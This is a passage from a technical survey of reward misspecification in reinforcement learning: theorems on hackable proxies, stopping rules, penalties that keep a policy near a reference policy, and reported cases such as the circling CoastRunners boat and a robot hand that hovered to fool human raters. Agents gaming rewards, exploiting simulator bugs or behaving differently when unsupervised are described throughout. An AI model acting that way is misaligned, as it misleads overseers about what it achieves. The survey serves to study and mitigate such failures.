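One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where the true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms differ in true value, a proxy that gives 1 for each can be safe or unsafe, depending on the values. It is safe if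 they are 1, 1.5 and 2. If they are 1, 1.5 and 3, it is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy that left out only the kitchen also fails. A policy that cleans the attic 60 percent of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

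The trouble comes from the way returns add up. Let $\mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)$ be the *visit count*, the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, with the rewards as weights. Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points that tie with a given policy under the true reward form a flat surface, and so do those that tie with it under the proxy. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them lies a wedge where the true return is higher than the given policy's and the proxy return is lower. If that policy gives every action some probability, small changes to it can shift its visit counts in every direction the environment permits. Some nearby policy therefore falls in the wedge,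 which makes the rewards hackable.

This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide, or if one reward has no such surface because all policies tie under it. Skalse and colleagues write in their abstract that, over all stochastic policies, one of the two rewards must be constant, but their theorem also allows two rewards that rank every policy identically. In a finite, discounted environment where every state is reachable, the dimension count in their proof implies that the only rewards with the same ranking as the true one are its positive multiples, with or without potential-based shaping added (after averaging over the next state).

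The theorem still holds if the designer considers only good policies, meaning all those within some small distance of the best return. It also holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both sets have some volume in the space of action probabilities. A finite set of policies, however, can have an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The designer can find one by gradually turning the true reward toward its opposite and stopping when a strictly ranked pair of policies first becomes tied, before any pair has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original version of this result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can keep their order, reverse it or make them tie, and none of these gives a useful new proxy. The paper also extends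 the impossibility result to learned models of an environment, but finds no counterpart there to the positive result for finite sets.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It includes policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training on the proxy would probably never find. In their example, a robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition therefore doesn't measure how likely harm is or how severe it would be.

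### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the harm that results when the written reward omits something that competes with what it includes. It models a person who values $L$ attributes and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. A resource limit prevents all the attributes from increasing together.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rose at first and then fell below where it had started, whichever two attributes the designer chose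 to reward.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy value among all states whose true value is at least some level $u$. The robot can then give up a little of an omitted attribute to gain a little of a rewarded one. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in that set, so its true value must be below $u$. The argument works for any $u$, however low, as long as the omitted attribute can still fall.

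These conditions fit some machines better than others. A simulated cheetah's posture cannot get worse than upside down, so the harm from omitting it is bounded. In the model, lowering one attribute also always frees resources for another, but a bad posture does not necessarily make a robot faster. Omitting gear wear on a real robot probably fits the conditions better, since running a motor harder may well increase speed and reduce durability.

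Two remedies also follow from the model. If the robot can hold all the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a true gain, but the designer would have to make it protect attributes that nobody listed. Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the objective. If the robot may waste resources, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once. But if it never wastes them, the designer can reward the attributes that currently matter most, and a small enough step is sure to help. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

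A related result concerns incentives. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang proved that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in any quality those measurements leave out.

### Why further training can hurt

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why the true reward often rises early in training and falls later.

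For example, a cleaning robot has a battery that holds 3 units of charge. Scrubbing a room takes 2 units and wiping one takes 1. The designer cares only about the average number of rooms scrubbed, $x$, but the written reward is $x + y$, where $y$ is the average number wiped. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise $x + y$ is to increase both equally, until the robot scrubs one room and wipes one, which uses all the charge. The written reward can still rise, because each scrub the robot drops frees enough charge for two wipes. Training therefore moves along the battery limit until the robot wipes three rooms and scrubs none. Over the whole process, the written reward goes from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true reward goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

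In general, the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, steepest ascent on the proxy from inside the solid improves both at first. When the ascent reaches a face, it has to turn, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

This gives a rule for when to stop training if the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. When training moves at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy direction, the angle between its movement and the true reward's direction may be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, further training can lower the true reward. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance in visit counts drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy direction.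 For the cleaning robot, $\theta$ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain is about 1.4 on the way to the battery limit and 0.45 along it, so under this rule training stops when the robot reaches the limit, with one room scrubbed.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, random environments and branching trees, using pairs of randomly generated rewards and mixtures of the two. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it often stops training too soon because it must work for all true rewards within the angle $\theta$. The average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment.

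If the designer underestimates $\theta$, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate for a large task. An optimiser that does not follow steepest ascent closely is less of a problem, because it can only make the rule stop at a worse point than necessary.

After optimization meets one face, the true reward may rise again or fall further. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some methods that use a proxy to select a language model's answers, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. The proof depends on a mathematical property of those selection methods, so it does not carry over to training a robot.

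### Staying near a reference policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define a reasonable proxy, requiring a positive correlation, $r$, between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that a fixed reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

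In one simulation, a few self-driving cars influence traffic that consists mostly of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed parks the self-driving cars on the motorway's entry ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem didn't show up in the correlation observed under normal driving.

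The remedy is to penalise policies for going where the reference policy seldom goes. Let $\Delta$ be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy. Then the gain in true return, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits have shifted from the reference policy's. It is 0 if they match, and 1 if the new policy visits the same places twice as often, on average, as the reference policy does. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder averages zero under the reference policy and has variance $1 - r^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a shift of size $\chi^2$ can raise its average by at most the square-root term.

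With $\chi^2 = 1$, $\Delta$ can be at most 1. The bound can therefore guarantee a true gain of up to 0.63 standard deviations if $r = 0.9$, but no more than 0.15 if $r = 0.3$. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. A designer who uses the bound can still avoid doing worse than the reference policy.

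The bound also requires the new policy to stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits at least occasionally. If a reference cheetah always runs upright, the bound does not apply to one that slides.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty on visits with the more common penalty on action probabilities. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true return over five runs, where higher is better.

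| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits beat the reference policy in all three tasks, though in pandemic control it recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved. These results use the best penalty weight for each method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this choice requires knowledge of the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

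Their own method trains against the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. It yields a better bound:

$$r\Delta - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta^2}$$

For $r = 0.9$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.8$, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 from the earlier formula. The method also had better worst-case returns across Liu and colleagues' test environments. But they say there is no principled way to choose $r$, and the values they settled on ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Places that the reference policy never visits also remain a problem, because the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. In their evaluation, Liu and colleagues left out trajectories that reached such places and reported separately how often each policy went there.

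Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, which is a much weaker requirement than Skalse and colleagues' condition on every pair of policies. The requirement is also easy to meet when the reference policy is poor. If a robot falls over most of the time under the reference policy, a policy that makes it fall slightly less often is good enough.

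### From worst cases to one robot

For HalfCheetah, the theorem on unhackable rewards adds little to what a designer can work out by hand. If the reward ranks a policy that slides above one that runs, the designer already knows it is hackable. The designer still needs to know whether training will find the sliding policy, and the 19.3 percent from Karwowski and colleagues' experiments is no guide because people do not write rewards at random.

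These proofs also rely on assumptions that don't always hold in practice. Most assume finitely many states and actions, while the cheetah has continuous angles and torques. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies only to sets of policies with some volume, but the policies that a neural network with limited parameters can represent may form a set without volume. They show that in infinite sets without volume, an unhackable proxy sometimes exists and sometimes doesn't.

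The positive guarantees need a number, $\theta$ or $r$, for how far the written reward is from the true one. A designer could estimate $r$ by scoring videos of the robot by hand. But if every video shows the robot cheetah on its feet, the designer can't tell how the reward treats it on its back, even if the correlation is perfect.

Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which better optimisation led HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, to cartwheel. It scored so much higher than earlier results that it broke the simulator.

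## Reported cases from robots and control tasks

Researchers have published dozens of cases like the cartwheeling cheetah, often with only a sentence and a short video. The most useful reports include the reward function, because readers can then work out why the odd behaviour earned a high reward.

### A brick measured from the wrong point

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. In one version of the published reward, the arm receives 0.125 per step while its fingers are close to the first brick, 0.25 while that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 while the bricks are stacked.

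During development, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues mention this in a single clause and attribute it to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Later accounts by Krakovna and colleagues and by the robotics researcher Irpan, in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), say the reward was the height of the brick's bottom face.

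The published reward gives a fixed amount when the brick is above 3 centimetres, on the grounds that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. Whether that is true depends on where the height is measured. Tipping a brick onto its side lifts one edge of its bottom face by the brick's full width, and turning it upside down lifts the whole face by the brick's height, though in both cases the brick is still resting on the table. Both accounts can be right if the published formula is a later version, but the paper doesn't give the faulty one.

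Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues' published stacking test checks only the position of the first brick's centre relative to the other brick, not which way up the first brick is. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

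In another failed version, the arm held the brick but would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the published values, this would be a failure of learning rather than a fault in the reward. Suppose that lowering the brick takes ten steps with no reward. The arm loses the 2.5 it would have earned by holding the brick, but a finished stack earns 0.75 more per step than holding, so the arm recovers the loss in four steps. However, the first moves toward stacking only lower the return, which makes stacking hard to learn. Popov and colleagues added a term that gives up to 0.25 more reward as the held brick nears its destination. They also found that the arm could learn from the stacking reward alone when attempts began at random points along a successful run.

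Irpan relays two similar stories from other researchers and says he has not seen videos of either. In one, a simulated arm had to reach a point above a table. The designer had defined the point relative to the table but had not fixed the table to the floor. The arm hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm. In the other, a simulated hand earned reward for how far a nail went into a hole. It punched the nail in instead of using a hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

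### Targets that come back

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent learned to steer its boat in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

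A boat that keeps moving forward can hit each target only once. If the course held 30 targets of equal value, for example, then by its eleventh lap a boat circling three of them as they reappeared would have a higher score than a boat that finished the race. The bicycle that rode in circles collected reward repeatedly in a similar way.

OpenAI reports no fix for this case. It suggests imitating human players, most of whom try to finish, or asking people to rate some episodes. It also suggests learning a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warns that this reward could also be wrong. Irpan describes a simpler alternative, which is to give a reward of 1 for finishing within a given time. That would remove the incentive to circle, but an untrained boat might seldom earn the reward.

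Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have circled if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. A designer could therefore read the scoring rule carefully and still miss the problem.

Their collection includes a first-hand account of a similar case from Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team built a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit, and the agents earned reward for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies regenerate their shields, and the agents learned to damage these enemies, let them recover and damage them again instead of killing them. The designers later patched the exploit. One way to patch such an exploit is to subtract reward for every shield point an enemy regains, so that a full cycle of damage and recovery yields no net reward. Penalizing the bicycle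 for moving away from its goal works the same way.

### A human judge with one camera

A faulty reward can also come from a person. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A program finds the reward function that best explains these choices and uses it to train the robot by reinforcement learning.

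In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. Hovering and gripping can look much alike on a flat screen. If people approve of both, the reward fitted to their judgments does not separate the two, and hovering is much easier. OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the behavior can arise without any intent to deceive, as long as people prefer the clips in which the hand hovers.

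The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which changed only what the evaluators could see and helped them judge depth.

### Gaps in a simulated world

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step, the hiders earn a reward of 1 if all are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, but the first 96 are a head start without rewards, so a team can earn at most 144.

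At first the playing area had no boundary, and some hiders learned to pick up a wall or a box, hold it as a shield and keep running. This kept them hidden, which was all they were rewarded for. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while Packt Hub, a trade site summarising OpenAI's post about the project, says it happened in rare cases.

The designers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. A single penalty of 10 would do little to offset the 144 points a hider could earn by fleeing. If the penalty applies at every step outside, however, it far outweighs both the 1 point for staying hidden and the penalty for being seen.

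Seekers learned to ride on boxes only after about 380 million games. By then the hiders were building shelters and locking the ramps at the edge of the area. A seeker would move a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, then grab the box and push itself along. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by learning to lock all the boxes before building, though small teams often ran out of time. The designers could have prevented the riding by applying the movement force only to agents touching the ground.

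Baker and colleagues list the riding as an exploit of a small inaccuracy in the environment, but they also count it among the six stages of strategy they present as their main result. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to distinguish an undesirable trick from a welcome new solution. OpenAI adds in its post that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend.

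The StarCraft team also found a fault in its environment. Jakob Foerster, another team member, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first runs without reward shaping, rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The designers changed the boundary rules to prevent this.

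### A humanoid without a height limit

Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, searched for many ways to walk instead of only the best one. Their algorithm sorts gaits into a grid by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, and tries to find a high-scoring gait for every cell. For the simulated humanoid, the score rewards forward progress and stability and penalises energy use. In one published gait, the robot jumps forward, with its left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and its right foot 22 percent.

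The same algorithm produced the humanoid that slid on its hips after the researchers removed the rule that ends an episode when the torso drops too low. They told Dharna and colleagues that they had assumed no gait could keep both feet off the ground almost all the time. Sliding still earned the robot reward for moving forward, and it filled an empty cell, which the algorithm favours. Restoring the height limit would end the episode when the robot falls, but the researchers had removed it on purpose to see what would happen.

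The limit also helps learning. Suppose a robot walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes for the rest of the episode. The energy penalties after the fall would count against the good steps before it. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this.

Ordinary training might never have found the hip slide. On the standard humanoid task, Batra and colleagues saved the intermediate policies from a run of the PPO algorithm. Those policies filled less than 1 percent of the grid, while their method filled about 99 percent. The two methods' best rewards were nearly the same, at 9,651 and 9,677.

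### When ending the episode pays

Ending an episode when the robot drops below a height limit discourages falling only if the robot would otherwise have kept earning positive rewards. If the later rewards would have been negative, falling increases the robot's total reward by cutting them off.

Irpan heard from a coworker about an agent that was learning to navigate a room. The episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

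For example, suppose every step costs 1 and reaching the goal, which takes 20 steps, pays 10. A robot that finishes gets

$$20 \times (-1) + 10 = -10$$

while a robot that leaves on its first step gets −1. With an exit penalty of $P$, leaving gives $-1 - P$, which is worse than −10 only if $P$ is greater than 9. Alternatively, the designer could raise the prize for finishing above 19.

These figures assume that the robot has already learned the best route. Early in training, a robot that takes 60 steps to finish gets −50, and one that wanders until a 200-step time limit gets −200. With an exit penalty of 10, leaving at once is better than either, at −11. The best route now gets a higher reward than leaving, but the robot may learn to leave before it finds that route.

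The designer could also remove the penalty for each step and rely on discounting to encourage speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the prize of 10 is worth about 8.3 after 20 steps and 5.5 after 60, while leaving is worth nothing, so the reward no longer favors leaving. But the reward is sparse, so the robot may take a long time to find the goal.

A *survival bonus* creates the opposite incentive because it rewards the robot for every step until the episode ends. If the reward for each step in the room were +1 instead of −1, finishing in 20 steps would give 30, but staying until the time limit would give 200. The prize would have to exceed 180 to make finishing worthwhile. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change the best policy when episodes have a fixed length, but here it changes the best policy from leaving as quickly as possible to never finishing.

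Walking robots can run into a milder form of this problem. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each time step it stays upright and another 1 for each time step it moves forward. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. Standing still earns 1,000. A beginner that walks but falls after 400 steps earns 800, so training may favour standing, even though a skilled walker could earn 2,000. If the designer halves the survival bonus, standing earns 500 and the beginner earns 600. Halving a similar reward also helped Ant get off its slope. But the bonus can also be too small. If a beginner's energy penalties exceed its other rewards, falling immediately gives the best return.

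Time limits cause a separate problem for algorithms that estimate future rewards. When a robot falls, there are no more rewards to estimate. When time runs out, the robot could have continued, and the code has to treat the two endings differently. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. If it could continue forever, its future rewards would be worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

Suppose each step earns a reward of 1 and the true value of a situation is 100. Code that treats the time limit as a fall records a value of 1 for the last step. HalfCheetah's 17 inputs do not include a clock, so the learner would be trained to value the same situation at 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the end. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the true value is −100 but the code records −1, so running out of time looks like a good result.

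If the limit exists only for convenience, the code should add the estimated value of the next state, as it does at every other step. In this example, that gives $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. The Gymnasium library reports the two kinds of ending separately so that code can tell when to add this value. If the deadline is part of the task, the robot's observations need to include the time left. For example, the hide-and-seek agents observe how much of the head start remains.

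### How common are these failures?

Collected cases don't show how often rewards are misspecified, and they favour behaviour that looks strange on video. People are probably less likely to report a robot that wears out its motors slightly too fast because its effort penalty is too small than a hand that throws a hammer. Some cases also get repeated many times, such as CoastRunners. Irpan at first thought its lesson was too obvious to deserve the attention it got, then realised that it was the most compelling video of a misspecified reward he knew. He notes that several presentations had used it since, and asks readers who want to cite an example from his essay to cite the original paper. That is sensible given how the story of the brick gained details.

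The robots in all these cases were simulated, as far as the accounts specify. Dharna and colleagues include a case from physical hardware, but it used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, rather than reinforcement learning. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal without capacitors. The scoring function sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds and rewarded amplified noise. One high-scoring circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. This shows that the problem is not limited to simulator bugs, but it is little evidence of how often a real robot will find such a loophole.

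Opinions differ on how common the problem is. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. Irpan wrote in 2018 that reward hacking was the exception and that agents much more often got stuck in poor local optima because they explored too little or too much. Both could be true, since a failure can be common and still happen less often than another. Neither claim is based on a count of cases. Irpan drew mainly on work from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, and algorithms have changed since then. Better exploration could leave fewer robots stuck but help others find loopholes.

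One of Irpan's own examples is a HalfCheetah that moves forward on its back. He guesses that it first learned to fall forward, because that earned more than standing still, and then found that a burst of force would flip it over for a little more reward. By then, pushing itself along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. He therefore blames exploration rather than the reward, which is right if running upright would have earned more.

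## Experiments with rewards known to be wrong

Irpan could only guess how his HalfCheetah ended up on its back. Researchers can test guesses like this if they also define the true reward and hide it from the agent. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the size of the network, and see whether the true reward and the one used in training diverge.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built an early set of tasks in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score of the behavior the designer wants. The tasks take place on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In one of them, Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest route crosses a cell that carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. The hidden score includes the punishment whenever the agent crosses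 that cell, supervised or not. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the difference. They also acknowledged that the test could seem unfair, because the agent never observes the score used to evaluate it.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used four simulations to look for what makes the gap grow. In the traffic simulation, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic simulation, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social restrictions each day. In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a diabetic patient every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over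 a river. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the first three tasks to test their penalties.

For these simulations, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards of three types. A *misweighting* includes everything the designer cares about but gets the relative importance wrong. An *ontological* fault uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A *scope* fault measures over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

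The table shows what happened as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Type | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
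| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with four of the five rewards with other faults. Nine hand-picked rewards are too few to rank the types of fault, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the damage comes from things the reward leaves out.

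Under Skalse and colleagues' theorem, nearly any reward that differs from the true one would count as hackable, yet four of these nine rewards did no harm as the networks grew. One of the four, in Riverraid, rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints.

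### A car that stops before the merge

In one of the abrupt cases, an earlier version of the traffic failure that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the written reward was average speed and the goal was short commutes. Small networks learned to merge the self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp.

For example, suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and that a merging car would slow everyone, itself included, to 18. If the car merges, the average speed is 18. If it stops, the average is

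$$\frac{20 \times 20 + 0}{21} \approx 19$$

so stopping earns more. On a one-kilometre stretch, the other drivers each save about 5.6 seconds. But once the stopped car's journey takes more than about 167 seconds, the average commute is longer than if the car had merged.

Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a *phase transition*. A designer who tested several small networks would have seen only cars that merged, and extending the trend to larger networks would have given little warning of the change.

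In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, while few people were visibly ill. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward still fell, because it included a penalty for the political damage done by restricting people's lives before they could see a reason for it.

Larger networks are not always more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in a single task. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one, as in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. The fault in the written reward was its low weight on smooth movement, which had done no harm when only network size varied. In the traffic task, letting the car choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the written reward about the same. In the pandemic task, more testing for infection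 gave the policy better information, but the true reward fell slightly and the written reward showed no clear change. The last two results are harder to explain as stronger optimisation, since the agents gained little or nothing on the reward they were optimising.

The glucose task raises a different problem because the researchers had to decide what counts as the true reward. The written reward measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At those prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, though many doctors would still prefer that treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate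 Reward Hacking* uses the same task with the two rewards swapped, so its goal is the behaviour that Pan and colleagues counted as a failure.

### Positive correlation and weak detectors

Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking can occur even when the written and true rewards are positively correlated. They ran each policy 30 times and measured the correlation between the two rewards, both very early in training and at the point where the written reward peaked. In most cases the correlation was positive and fairly high, though lower after training. Among the four tasks, it was negative only for the merging car.

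A correlation between written and true reward across runs of one policy is weak evidence of what will happen when the policy changes. Suppose an early policy's runs give written and true rewards of (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), and a trained policy's runs give (6, 1), (7, 2) and (8, 3). Training has raised the average written reward by 5 and lowered the average true reward by 4, even though the two rewards are perfectly correlated within each policy.

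Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the harmful policies without seeing the true reward. Each detector had a trusted policy with acceptable performance. It ran the unknown policy and measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed in the same situations. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen harmful policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

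No detector worked well in every test. One that averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 88.9 percent on a highway bottleneck but 52.7 percent on the merging car. Another, based on the range of the Hellinger distance, scored 71.4 percent on the merging car and 88.1 percent on the pandemic task, but 57.1 percent when the reward measured speed only near the merge. Each test used between 10 and 23 policies, and Pan and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. Distance from a trusted policy is also a crude signal, because a policy that has improved will act differently too.

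### Screening experience before learning from it

Detectors like these judge a finished policy. The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead screens each new piece of experience before the agent learns from it. It works with algorithms, including relatives of Q-learning, that store past steps in memory and train on samples of them. Each stored step, or *transition*, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

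The learner starts with some data that contains no hacking. From this data it trains a model $\hat r$ that predicts rewards and an estimate $\hat Q$ of future return. When a new transition arrives, it makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without. It then runs both resulting policies for $n$ steps and scores them by

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\, \hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

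using the predictors as they stood before the copies trained. If the copy that used the new transition scores at least as well, the transition goes into memory. Otherwise the learner discards it and restarts the episode.

In a small grid task called Box Moving, the agent steps on arrows to move a box, and the designer wants the box to go up. A cell at the bottom gives 5 points by mistake. A copy of the agent that trains on this reward learns to keep returning to the cell, which moves the box down. The reward model was trained without the 5 points, so it gives that copy a lower score, and the learner discards the transition.

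Screening requires a lot of computation. With the default settings for the grid tasks, one check takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps, so the learner runs a check only when a reward differs noticeably from the prediction. Even so, training took 1.8 times as long for a simulated robot arm and 4.2 times as long for HalfCheetah, where the time rose from 65 minutes to 272.

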